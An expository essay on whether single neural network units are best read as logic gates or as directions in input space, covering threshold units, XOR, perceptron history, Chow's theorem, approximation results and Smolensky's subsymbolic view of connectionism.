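# Reading neural network units as logic gates or as directions

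## A threshold unit and two ways of reading its weights

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit takes in numbers from the network's input or from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the products and outputs a result that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text.

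There are two established ways to describe what a single unit does. The logical reading treats the unit as a gate that opens when certain conditions hold, and its weights as amounting to a rule built from AND, OR and NOT. The directional reading treats the weights as a direction in the space of possible inputs, and the unit as measuring how far an input lies along that direction. Both readings describe the same arithmetic, but they differ on what a person may conclude from the weights, for instance about how the unit will respond to an untried input, or whether its output amounts to a claim that could be true or false.

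### The unit and its boundary

The simplest kind of unit, the threshold unit, outputs 1 ("fires") when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced its ancestor in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s learned its weights from examples. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

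The sum is usually written w·x. *Lattice induced threshold functions and Boolean functions* (2013) gives this as the classical definition for inputs that are each 0 or 1. Some authors require the sum to exceed θ rather than reach it, and many move θ to the other side of the inequality and call −θ the bias, b. The examples below don't depend on these choices.

The list of weights, treated as an arrow, is the weight vector. The input points whose weighted sum equals θ form a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The boundary is perpendicular to the weight vector because moving along the boundary leaves the sum unchanged. Changing θ shifts the boundary along the weight vector without rotating it.

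### One direction, several rules

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, builds both AND and OR from two inputs that each have a weight of 1, with a threshold of 1.5 for AND and 0.5 for OR. The last two columns show the same four input pairs in another common code, with −1 for false and +1 for true.

| Inputs as 0/1 | Sum | Fires at 1.5 (AND) | Fires at 0.5 (OR) | Inputs as −1/+1 | Sum |
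|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | no | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no | yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | no | yes | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | yes | yes | (1, 1) | 2 |

These are two different gates on the logical reading, but on the directional reading they share one direction and differ only in their cut-off points. The weight vector (1, 1) alone is not enough to identify the gate.

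A unit's rule doesn't determine the direction of its weights either. Weights of (2, 1) with a threshold of 2.5 also give AND, since only the full sum of 3 exceeds the threshold, but the arrow now leans towards the first input. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) notes that every threshold function on 0/1 inputs has uncountably many separating hyperplanes.

The threshold also depends on the code for true and false. If s stands for an input in the −1/+1 code, then x = (1 + s)/2, and substituting this into x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 gives s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1. The AND threshold therefore changes from 1.5 to 1, and the same substitution changes the OR threshold from 0.5 to −1. If the OR unit keeps its threshold of 0.5 but receives −1/+1 inputs, one true and one false input give a sum of 0, which is below the threshold. The unit then computes AND, although its weights and threshold are the same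 as before.

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks whose units take only the values −1 and +1. In such a unit with n inputs of weight 1, AND needs a threshold of n − 1 and OR needs −(n − 1). A three-input majority gate outputs the value that at least two of its inputs share, so it computes AND of two inputs when the third is held at −1 and OR when the third is held at +1.

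### When one input makes up for another

So far every input has been true or false. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the same AND unit, with weights (1, 1) and threshold 1.5, fires on (3, −1), because 3 − 1 = 2 is above the threshold. The large first input makes up for the second, which is further from "on" than any input in the table.

The condition "both inputs are at least 1" is still sufficient for firing, since the sum is then at least 2, but it is no longer necessary. The unit also fires under other conditions, such as "the first is at least 3 and the second at least −1". Each condition describes a corner-shaped region of the plane, and the true firing region is everything on one side of a slanted line. A finite list of corners makes a staircase that never fills the region up to the line, whereas the directional description covers the whole region with one inequality.

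The rule fails more badly when the inputs can range more widely. If each input must lie between 0 and 1, the unit fires only if both are at least 0.5, because each can contribute at most 1. The unit then approximates AND, firing at (0.8, 0.8) but not at (0.7, 0.7). One input can fully substitute for the other only when the range is wider.

### What each reading commits its user to

The logical reading naturally explains a unit in terms of its minimal firing sets. A minimal firing set is a set of inputs that makes the unit fire whatever the other inputs are, with no input that can be removed without losing that guarantee. If all the weights are positive, the list of minimal firing sets determines the whole function. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives this result for functions in which switching an input on can never switch the output off. In its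 example, a student passes by succeeding in at least three of four subjects. A unit with four weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 computes this function. It has four minimal firing sets, one for each way of choosing three subjects. A shorter description is a 3-of-4 rule, which is an instance of the M-of-N rules that require at least M of N listed conditions.

When the weights are unequal, the two readings differ even on 0/1 inputs. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a person deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has weight 6, a willing companion 2, and nearby public transport 2. At a threshold of 5, the person goes exactly when the weather is good. At a threshold of 3, there are two minimal firing sets: good weather alone, or the companion and the transport together.

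In the directional reading, weather counts three times as much as either of the other factors in both units. This is misleading at the threshold of 5. The companion and transport weights are positive, but they add up to only 4, so changing those inputs cannot alter the decision. Elser and Lal call an input relevant only if flipping it flips the output for some setting of the others, so by that definition weather is the only relevant input at this threshold.

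The logical reading has a limitation too, because it omits how close a case is to the boundary and how much a change in one input offsets a change in another. This information matters when category membership is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* says neural networks are attractive partly because they suit graded categories and can pick up statistical patterns that "would be very hard to express as hard and fast rules".

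### Graded units

Most modern networks no longer use the step. They are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. Hanada explains that this doesn't work with a step because the output stays flat as a weight changes and then jumps, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. The standard replacements are the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In both, z is the weighted sum minus the threshold.

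With a sigmoid in place of the step, the AND unit computes AND only weakly, with outputs of about 0.62 on (1, 1), 0.38 when one input is on and 0.18 when neither is. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten changes these outputs to 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero. This scaling doesn't move the boundary, so it wouldn't change the outputs of a step unit. In a sigmoid unit, the length of the weight vector matters as well as its direction, and a longer vector makes the unit behave more like a gate.

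A ReLU outputs 0 for every input below the threshold, as a gate does, but above the threshold its output is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary. The AND unit outputs 0 on the three inputs that should not fire it, 0.5 on both (1, 1) and (3, −1), and 4.5 on (3, 3).

### Linear separability and XOR

A function on 0/1 inputs is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the inputs that give 1 on one side and all the inputs that give 0 on the other. A single threshold unit can compute exactly these functions. Fourteen of the sixteen functions of two inputs are linearly separable (Levin, 2026, *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*). The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its complement.

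A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. To fire on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. To not fire on (0, 0), it needs θ > 0, and to not fire on (1, 1), it needs w₁ + w₂ < θ. But the first two conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* gives a more general test. No hyperplane can separate the inputs that should fire the unit from those that should not if and only if some inputs from the first group have the same vector sum as an equal number from the second, with repeats allowed. For XOR, (1, 0) + (0, 1) and (0, 0) + (1, 1) both equal (1, 1). The test also rules out the simple function "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". The share of functions that are separable falls quickly as inputs are added, from 104 of 256 with three inputs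 to 1,882 of 65,536 with four.

The standard remedy is a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. Hanada writes XOR as AND(NAND, OR), where NAND is the negation of AND. One hidden unit computes OR with weights (1, 1) and threshold 0.5, and another computes NAND with weights (−1, −1) and threshold −1.5. The output unit is the AND unit from before, which takes their outputs as its inputs.

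Both readings suit this small network. As logic, it computes "at least one, and not both". As geometry, the two hidden units draw parallel lines across the square of inputs, and the network accepts the cases in the strip between them. If we write the hidden outputs as (OR, NAND), the input (0, 0) goes to (0, 1), the input (1, 1) goes to (1, 0), and the mixed inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both go to (1, 1). No single line could separate the two mixed inputs from the other two inputs, but the hidden layer maps them to the same point. That point lies in the layer's activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of the layer's units. Most of the modern argument about directions concerns directions in activation spaces.

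Dehghani (2026) observes in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that networks can build every Boolean function of finitely many inputs by combining units in this way. The hidden units must be nonlinear for this to work. Hanada shows that two layers of plain weighted sums reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR.

Levin argues that extra layers were never the only way to compute XOR, because one can add a coordinate instead. If the unit has a third input equal to x₁x₂, a plane separates the two classes, and the unit can compute XOR by testing whether x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0.5. This is correct, but it differs less from adding a hidden layer than it seems to, because on 0/1 inputs x₁x₂ is AND, and something has to compute that gate first. An added coordinate helps only if it is a nonlinear function of the original inputs.

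### Three questions in one dispute

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, whether by one unit or by a direction in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, directions and nodes of a circuit, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. On the directional account in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), each feature has its own vector, and a layer's activation is the sum of those vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Some researchers hold that a layer can store more features than it has units, an idea known as superposition. Propositional content is what a state represents as being the case, such as that both switches are on, and a state that has it can be true or false.

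With these terms in place, the dispute over gates and directions turns out to be about three things at once.

The weights and threshold, together with the range and coding of the inputs, determine which function the unit computes. Given all of these, arithmetic is enough to work out the function and to explain why the AND unit fires on (3, −1).

A unit's own weights don't show how the rest of the network uses its output. Suppose the ReLU version of the AND unit feeds a later unit. If the later unit fires on anything above 0.1, then (1, 1) and (3, 3) have the same effect and the network is using the first unit as a gate. If the later unit fires only above 2, the size of the first unit's output matters. If the connecting weight is zero, the network computes AND but doesn't use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must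 be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly states its hypothesis, that directions represent features, in terms of features "used by neural networks". Testing for use requires an intervention, which means changing the activations or weights and observing the effect on the output.

If the AND unit is connected to a car's door and seat-belt sensors, one might say that its firing means the car is ready to drive. But if the belt sensor sticks at 1, the unit can fire with the belt undone. Then either the unit has represented something false, or it has correctly computed AND of two numbers and only the sensor is wrong. Knowing what function the unit computes and what effects it has downstream does not obviously settle which description is right.

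Levin moves between these questions in a single argument, claiming that the AND unit "states a proposition" in two dimensions, while a hyperplane in ten thousand dimensions only "indicates a direction". The evidence is Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, under which a single hyperplane in a space of many dimensions can make nearly any division of a set of points into two groups, as long as the number of points is comfortably less than twice the number of dimensions. The theorem concerns which functions a unit can compute, not whether its output has propositional content. Even in two dimensions, the AND unit stops behaving like AND once an input can be 3.

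## Logical neurons, perceptrons and threshold logic from 1943

The idea that a unit's firing states a proposition is older than the threshold unit. In the 1920s Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, was looking for the smallest possible mental event, which he named a psychon. A psychon either happened or did not, and its occurrence implied that its cause had happened earlier. According to Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, McCulloch realized in 1929 that nerve impulses are all-or-none too. If each impulse was a psychon, then excitation and inhibition between neurons were logical operations on propositions. The evidence for these early years is thin because it consists of McCulloch's later recollections.

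McCulloch lacked the mathematics to turn this into a theory, but Walter Pitts, who began working with him around the end of 1941, had it. Pitts came from Nicolas Rashevsky's group in Chicago, which already modelled networks of neurons using differential equations for firing rates. Piccinini finds no use of logic in that group's work before McCulloch arrived. The logical reading came from a theory of mind whose elements had to be true or false, not from any failure of the continuous models to fit measurements.

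### How a pulse came to stand for a proposition

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote N₃(t) for the statement that neuron 3 fires at time t, counting time in steps of one synaptic delay. Each firing corresponded to the proposition that the neuron had just received the input it needed. Every neuron in their diagrams needs two active excitatory synapses to fire. If neurons 1 and 2 each have one synapse on neuron 3, neuron 3 fires at t exactly when both fired at t − 1, so it computes AND. If they each have two, either one alone can make neuron 3 fire, so it computes OR.

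Any McCulloch-Pitts neuron can be written as a logical formula. The formula covers every combination of excitatory inputs that supplies enough active synapses to reach the threshold. The neuron fires if, one step earlier, all the inputs in at least one combination were active and no inhibitory input was. This is an OR of ANDs, joined by AND to a NOT for each inhibitory input. Removing every combination that contains a smaller one leaves the minimal firing sets.

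This translation needed five assumptions. Neurons are all-or-none, so a statement about firing is either true or false. A fixed number of active synapses excites a neuron whatever its recent history, so one formula holds at every moment. The only delay is at the synapse, so events fall into equal time steps. An active inhibitory synapse always prevents firing. The connections never change.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that the last two assumptions are false of real nervous systems, but they argued that any net that breaks either one has an equivalent that satisfies it. Their argument about inhibition bears directly on the two readings. An inhibitory synapse that raises the threshold is now called a negative weight, and enough excitation can outweigh it, whereas no amount of excitation can outweigh a veto. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net with extra neurons can reproduce the effect of the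 negative weight using only vetoes, though its answer may come some steps later. With on-or-off inputs, then, logic can always express a trade-off between weights, but this requires a larger net.

McCulloch and Pitts used the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for an instant, but cold if the contact lasts longer. In their net, the heat-sensation neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then stopped. The cold-sensation neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. The formulas describe this net exactly but, as with the stuck seat-belt sensor, they don't determine whether the heat neuron's pulse after a brief touch of cold is false.

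### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to write a logical formula for each neuron in a net without loops, and how to build such a net from a given formula. The formula has to be false when all its parts are false, because a neuron with no excitation never fires. A net can therefore express "A and not B", but not "not B" alone. John von Neumann adopted the method in 1945 to describe the design of digital computers, and engineers still build circuits from logic gates.

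Nets with loops were harder to analyze, because activity can circulate indefinitely and a formula may have to refer to the distant past. Piccinini calls this part of the paper almost impenetrable and notes that it contains errors. It ends by stating, without proof, that nets equipped with a tape and scanners can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and that nets alone can compute less. Later authors, and McCulloch himself, claimed that the paper had proved the nets equivalent to Turing machines. In the 1950s, Stephen Kleene proved that the nets are instead equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states.

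McCulloch and Pitts also give no argument for their claim that a neuron's response is "factually equivalent" to a proposition. They trace the idea to earlier considerations that they leave out. Piccinini distinguishes their simplification of neurons, which allowed formulas to describe the firing, from their assumption that each pulse has propositional content. They seem to have thought that the simplification justified the assumption, which Piccinini finds "dubious at best".

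The objection is a good one. Two switches in series make a lamp light exactly when both are closed, and an electrician can write a true formula for the lamp without supposing that the lamp asserts anything. The formula is a proposition about the lamp. For the lamp's light to be itself a proposition about the switches, some further condition must hold, and McCulloch never said what that condition was.

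### Rosenblatt's objection to logical brain models

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, criticised the logical models on other grounds. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he complained of a profusion of brain models that were "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms", and named McCulloch, Pitts and Kleene among their makers. Such models needed exact wiring and timing, and used neurons wastefully. Rosenblatt thought the fault was one of principle and that refinement would not make the models realistic, though their defenders expected it to. Investigators knew only the gross organisation of real brains, not their precise connections, so he argued that symbolic logic was poorly suited to describing them and proposed using probability theory instead.

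Rosenblatt accepted the threshold unit and built the perceptron from such units. In a perceptron, a retina of on-or-off sensory points sends signals through random connections to a layer of association units, which feed response units. Each association unit has a "value", the strength of the signal it sends on. In the simplest version, this value rises by one every time the unit is active while the experimenter forces the correct response.

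Under this learning rule, the perceptron classifies a new figure by how much its pattern of activity overlaps with those of the training figures. Suppose there are two responses, "square" and "circle", and each A-unit feeds one of them. After training, the value of an A-unit on the "square" side is the number of training squares that activated it. When a new figure appears, the "square" side adds up the values of its active units. That total equals the number of active "square" units that the new figure shares with each training square, summed over all the training squares. The "circle" side does the same for circles, and the larger total determines the response.

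Rosenblatt's perceptron separates squares from circles with a hyperplane, though his paper never mentions one. If we count the values on the "square" side as positive weights and those on the "circle" side as negative weights, the response is "square" when the weighted sum is above 0. Each figure is a point in the activation space of the A-units, and training sets the weight vector.

The condition for success is also statistical. An A-unit that responds to one square must be more likely than an average A-unit to respond to another square, and less likely than average to respond to a circle. If this holds, performance on new figures approaches the same limit as performance on the training figures. If the stimuli are random dots with arbitrary labels, performance on new ones stays at chance. Rosenblatt calculated that a few thousand A-units would make errors on squares and circles negligible,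 and reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer agreed with the theory's main predictions.

No single A-unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron needs a meaning that can be put into words. Memory is spread across the A-units, so losing some of them slightly weakens every learned association without destroying any. Logic appears only at the output, where Rosenblatt suggested coding 100 classes of stimulus with seven yes-or-no responses such as "dark or light" and "tall or short".

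He also admitted that the perceptron had great difficulty with relations, as in "name the object left of the square", although it could learn to name the colour of a figure on the left and the shape of a figure on the right.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the final unit can compute when each A-unit receives input from at most d points of the retina. They showed that the perceptron can decide whether the number of lit points is odd only if some A-unit receives input from every point. The proof averages the weights over all rearrangements of the points. The final sum then depends only on the number k of lit points, and it is a polynomial in k of degree at most d. For a retina of n points, the sum must cross the threshold n times as k goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree d can do this at most d times, so d must be at least n. XOR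 is the case with two points. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed d is enough to tell whether a figure is connected.

### How many rules one unit can compute

Electrical engineers studied threshold units intensively in the 1960s, in part by counting the functions that a single unit can compute. The catalogue entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* gives the totals for up to nine inputs.

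| Inputs | Boolean functions | Computable by one unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The number of threshold functions grows quickly, to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ at nine inputs. A formula in OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, splits this total according to which inputs matter and which of them have negative weights. This leaves the number of distinct rules in which every input matters and every weight is positive. There are two such rules for two inputs, AND and OR. For three inputs there are nine: AND, OR, two-out-of-three, three versions of "A and (B or C)" and three versions of "A or (B and C)". A person can understand any of these at a glance. For four inputs there are 96.

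The same functions can be sorted by direction. Three inputs give eight possible input points, which fall at eight different distances along a typical direction. A unit can cut at any of the seven gaps between them and fire on either side, so one direction yields 14 functions. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) counts 102 separable functions of three inputs, excluding the two constant functions, and concludes that covering them takes at least eight directions. Functions that aren't separable can still have a simple layout along a direction. For example, the function "an odd number of inputs are on" forms four alternating bands along (1, 1, 1), though a single unit can't compute it because a unit makes only one cut.

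### One direction at two thresholds

AND and OR share a direction and differ only in threshold. With four inputs and unequal weights, changing the threshold can also change a single input's role. Let inputs A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and write AB for A and B both on. At threshold 5, the unit fires on AB (sum 7), AC (6), AD (5) and BC (5), but not on BD (4), CD (3) or any single input. Every larger set that fires contains one of those four pairs. At threshold 6, AB and AC still fire, but AD and BC do not. B, C and D together now form a minimal firing set, because they sum to 6 and no two of them reach it.

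| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing sets | AB, AC, AD, BC | AB, AC, BCD |
| Inputs that fire it, of 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Settings of the others in which A is decisive, of 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The same for B | 3 | 3 |
| The same for C | 3 | 3 |
| The same for D | 1 | 1 |

In the directional reading, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 is one step along a fixed direction, past the two input patterns whose sum is 5. In the logical reading, the role of D changes completely. D matters at threshold 5 only when A is on and B and C are off, but at threshold 6 only when A is off and B and C are on.

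The arrow is misleading about B and C. Their weights of 3 and 2 suggest that B counts for more, but swapping the two inputs leaves the minimal firing sets unchanged at either threshold. With a threshold of 5, the original weights compute the same function as weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 with a threshold of 4, in which B and C have equal weights.

### Chow's theorem

The lower rows of the table relate to a result that C.-K. Chow published in 1961. We code inputs and outputs as −1 and +1 and average over all input combinations. A unit's Chow parameters, as they are now called, are its average output and, for each input, the average product of that input and the output. A unit with n inputs therefore has n + 1 parameters. Chow proved that they distinguish a threshold function from every other Boolean function of the same inputs.

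For an input with a positive weight, the average of the product is the fraction of the other inputs' settings for which that input determines the output. In the example, these averages are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 at both thresholds. Only the average output differs, which is +1/8 for threshold 5 and −1/8 for threshold 6. By Chow's theorem, no other function of four inputs has the same five averages as either of these.

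De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012) reproduce the short proof in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*. Let f be a threshold function, and let s(x) be its weighted sum minus its threshold, adjusted slightly if necessary so that it is never 0. Let g be any Boolean function with the same n + 1 averages as f.

1. The quantity s(x) is a combination of the inputs and a constant, so the average of s(x)·f(x) is the same combination of the Chow parameters. The same is true of g. Since the parameters agree, the average of s(x)·(f(x) − g(x)) is 0.
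2. Wherever f and g disagree, f(x) − g(x) is +2 if f is +1 and −2 if f is −1, so it has the same sign as s(x). Their product is then positive.
3. An average of terms that are never negative can be 0 only if every term is 0. So f and g never disagree.

The theorem links the two readings because either one can supply the averages. Given only the logical rule, a reader can find them from the truth table by counting the cases in which each input is decisive, without choosing weights. Geometrically, the same numbers determine how many input points fire the unit and where the centre of those points lies. At threshold 5, the example unit has nine firing points, with A on in seven, B and C in six each, and D in five. Many sets of points can share their size and centre with other sets, but a set that a hyperplane separates from the rest cannot.

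The guarantee fails for XOR, which no hyperplane separates. De and colleagues note that the Chow parameters of any parity function on two or more inputs are all 0, so XOR and its complement have the same averages. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (2018) extends the approach to units that also weigh products of inputs, by adding averages for those products. For XOR, the average of the output times x₁x₂ is −1, which is enough to identify the function.

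The averages differ from the weights, although both give one number for each input. In the example the weights are in the ratio 4:3:2:1 and the averages in the ratio 5:3:3:1. These averages happen to work as weights, with suitable thresholds, but Chow's proof gives no method for finding weights from averages. Recovering the exact function from its averages is hard. De and colleagues point out that even checking a proposed answer amounts to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which no known method does efficiently. Approximating the function is easier, and they give an efficient algorithm. They also prove that if a function's averages are close to those of a threshold function, the two functions agree on most input combinations, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of inputs grows.

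### Majority rules

By Chow's theorem, n + 1 numbers are enough to describe a unit with n inputs, but a list of its minimal firing sets can be much longer. For example, a majority unit gives every input a weight of 1 and fires when more than half of its inputs are on. It has 10 minimal firing sets with five inputs (any three of them) and 352,716 with 21 inputs (any 11). Adding two more inputs makes the list nearly four times as long.

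This list can't be shortened as long as the rule remains an OR of ANDs without negations. A conjunction must name at least 11 inputs to guarantee a majority. When exactly 11 inputs are on, some conjunction must be true, and only the one that names exactly those 11 can be. Each of the 352,716 choices of 11 inputs therefore needs its own conjunction.

Using a different kind of rule removes the difficulty. "At least 11 of these 21" is an M-of-N rule, a form that later rule-extraction methods adopted, and it is as short for 21 inputs as for five. Nested formulas, which alternate ANDs and ORs over several levels, also help. Servedio (2003) proved in *Monotone Boolean Formulas can Approximate Monotone Linear Threshold Functions* that such formulas can match any threshold function with positive weights to any fixed accuracy, and that their size grows only as a power of the number of inputs. Whether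 a unit has a short rule therefore depends on the kind of rule and on how many errors one will accept.

### A few large weights or many comparable ones

In *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* (2007), Servedio showed that a rule using only a few inputs cannot closely approximate majority. He measured errors on random inputs, with −1 and +1 equally likely in each position. When there are many inputs, any function that uses fewer than half of them disagrees with the majority on more than a fifth of cases. The best guess from half of the inputs is the majority of that half. The other half has the opposite majority half of the time, and in about half of those cases it does so by a larger margin, so the guess is wrong about a quarter of the time. Using more inputs reduces the error slowly, and with nine-tenths of them it is still about 10%.

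Weights that fall quickly give a different kind of rule. If A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, they act as the digits of a binary number, and the unit fires when that number reaches the threshold. At threshold 11 the rule is "A and (B or (C and D))". Every threshold gives a nested rule of this form that uses each input at most once. If a few errors are acceptable, the rule can be even shorter. Servedio's example is a unit that compares two long binary numbers. If its weights are whole numbers, they must grow exponentially with the number of digits for the comparison to be exact. But two random numbers rarely agree in their first seven digits, so a unit that uses only those digits makes fewer than one error in 100, however long the numbers are.

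Servedio's proof treats these as separate cases, and De and colleagues use a measure called the critical index to tell them apart. They sort the weights by size, largest first, and compare each weight with the combined length of itself and all the weights after it, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The critical index is the first position where the weight is no more than a small chosen fraction τ of that length, which means that every later weight is also within that limit.

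Before the critical index, each weight's square is more than a fraction τ² of the sum of squares of that weight and all later ones, so removing the weights in order shrinks the sum geometrically. If the critical index comes late, the weights left after the first few dozen or few hundred, depending on τ, are together too small to change the output often. Dropping their inputs leaves a rule on the inputs with large weights. The number of inputs in this rule depends on the accuracy wanted, not on how many inputs the unit has.

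If the critical index is 1, all the unit's weights are comparable, so the Berry–Esseen theorem applies. This is a version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error bound. It implies that on random inputs the weighted sum is Gaussian up to an error of about τ, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector. With 10,000 inputs and weights of 1, the standard deviation is 100. A unit with a threshold of 100 then fires on about 16% of inputs, an estimate that uses only the ratio of the threshold to the length of the weight vector. Each input moves the sum by one-hundredth of a standard deviation, so knowing a handful of them barely helps predict whether the unit will fire.

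Many units combine the two readings. Servedio uses one with n inputs of weight 1, one further input of weight n, and a threshold of n, all in the −1/+1 code. The unit never fires when the heavy input is −1, and takes a majority of the other inputs when it is +1. It is natural to describe the unit as a gate on the heavy input and a position along a direction for the rest.

A unit with many weights of similar size can be described compactly, though not by a few conditions. Servedio shows that rounding its weights to fairly coarse whole numbers changes few of its outputs, so a weighted count with a cut-off approximates the unit well.

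The difference also appears in the Chow parameters. If all the weights are positive, the parameters for the inputs add up to the unit's total influence, the expected number of inputs that are decisive on a random case. The total is 1.5 for the 4-3-2-1 unit at either threshold and about 3.7 for a majority of 21. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, prove that any threshold function can be closely approximated using a number of inputs proportional to the square of its total influence, times a factor that depends on the accuracy. This bound doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed for majority, because the square of majority's total influence is already proportional to its number of inputs. *Public projects, Boolean functions and the borders of Border's theorem* (2015) notes that majority has the highest total influence of all functions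 in which switching an input on never switches the output off.

Given this mathematics, Rosenblatt and the logicians seem to have disagreed partly because they were describing different kinds of units. McCulloch and Pitts drew neurons with two or three inputs, each able to decide the outcome, and a short rule describes such neurons exactly. Rosenblatt's response units summed over hundreds or thousands of A-units with comparable values, and he calculated their error rates from the normal curve.

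His claim that a perceptron can lose part of its A-units without much harm is compatible with the 10% error for a majority with a tenth of its inputs missing, because the inputs differ. Most random inputs to a majority unit fall near the boundary, where a few missing votes can change the result, whereas squares and circles that a perceptron has learned to tell apart can fall well to either side.

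The same caution applies to every approximation result here that assumes random, independent inputs. If 21 inputs always switch on and off together, their majority always matches any one of them, so a one-condition rule is exact on every input the unit will receive. Dropping a unit's small weights may change its output on only 1% of random inputs, but those could be the inputs that occur in use. You can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

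## Whether weights can hold beliefs: the connectionist debate, 1986–2000

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training networks with hidden layers. It calculates how much each weight contributes to the output error and adjusts all the weights together. Nobody chose the resulting weights, so what they meant, if anything, was an open question.

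Psychologists and philosophers took up the question as part of connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind using neural networks. McCulloch had treated each neuron's pulse as a proposition. Many connectionists abandoned that idea, and the debate shifted to whether some larger part of a network, such as a pattern of activity or a set of weights, could have propositional content the way a belief does.

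### Smolensky's subsymbolic view

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gave one of the most detailed answers. He was writing about intuition, which for him included perception, fluent speech and practised skill, but not consciously following rules. He proposed that the state of the intuitive mind at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and that an equation containing the weights determines how the list changes. A concept a person could name corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky called this approach subsymbolic because the units correspond to fragments of symbols.

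He rejected the simpler idea that each unit stands for a concept and each weight for the strength of an association. He reasoned that symbolic models, which manipulate sentence-like structures by rules, get their power by performing complex operations on symbols with simple meanings. A network's operations are simple, so he thought the meanings had to be complex.

Smolensky's best-known example concerns coffee. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves active features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". These features represent coffee, but only coffee in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave a different set. The simplest directional reading would give coffee one direction in activation space, whereas Smolensky expected a family of similar vectors. He thought they were similar enough for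 a network to treat them in similar ways.

Some connectionist models use units that are only on or off, which makes them look like logic gates. Smolensky argued that their 1s and 0s are better understood as numbers to multiply and add than as symbols for true and false, and that such models are simplified versions of continuous ones. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic of a single step unit, so for such a unit his claim is about which description will explain more, not about what the unit computes.

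Smolensky argued that a positive weight from unit a to unit b amounts to a soft constraint that b should be active if a is. A hard rule has consequences by itself, but other constraints can override a soft one, so only the whole set of soft constraints has consequences. For example, suppose b has a threshold of 1, a weight of 2 from a and a weight of −3 from c. Then a alone makes b fire, and adding c stops it. In classical logic, by contrast, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Smolensky's argument counts against reading each weight as a separate rule, but it doesn't exclude a logical reading of the whole unit, because "a and not c" is a hard rule that describes b exactly.

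In 1988, Paul Smolensky compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. In his view, symbolic rules approximately describe a network's large-scale behaviour, and the network's numerical laws should explain when the approximation is good. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued the same year that thought needs symbols with combinatorial structure, and that networks could at most implement such a symbolic system. If a network merely implemented a symbolic program, its behaviour could be described exactly in terms of concepts, and Smolensky's central hypothesis, that no such exact description exists, would be false. He thought a substantial test of the hypothesis was at least a decade away.

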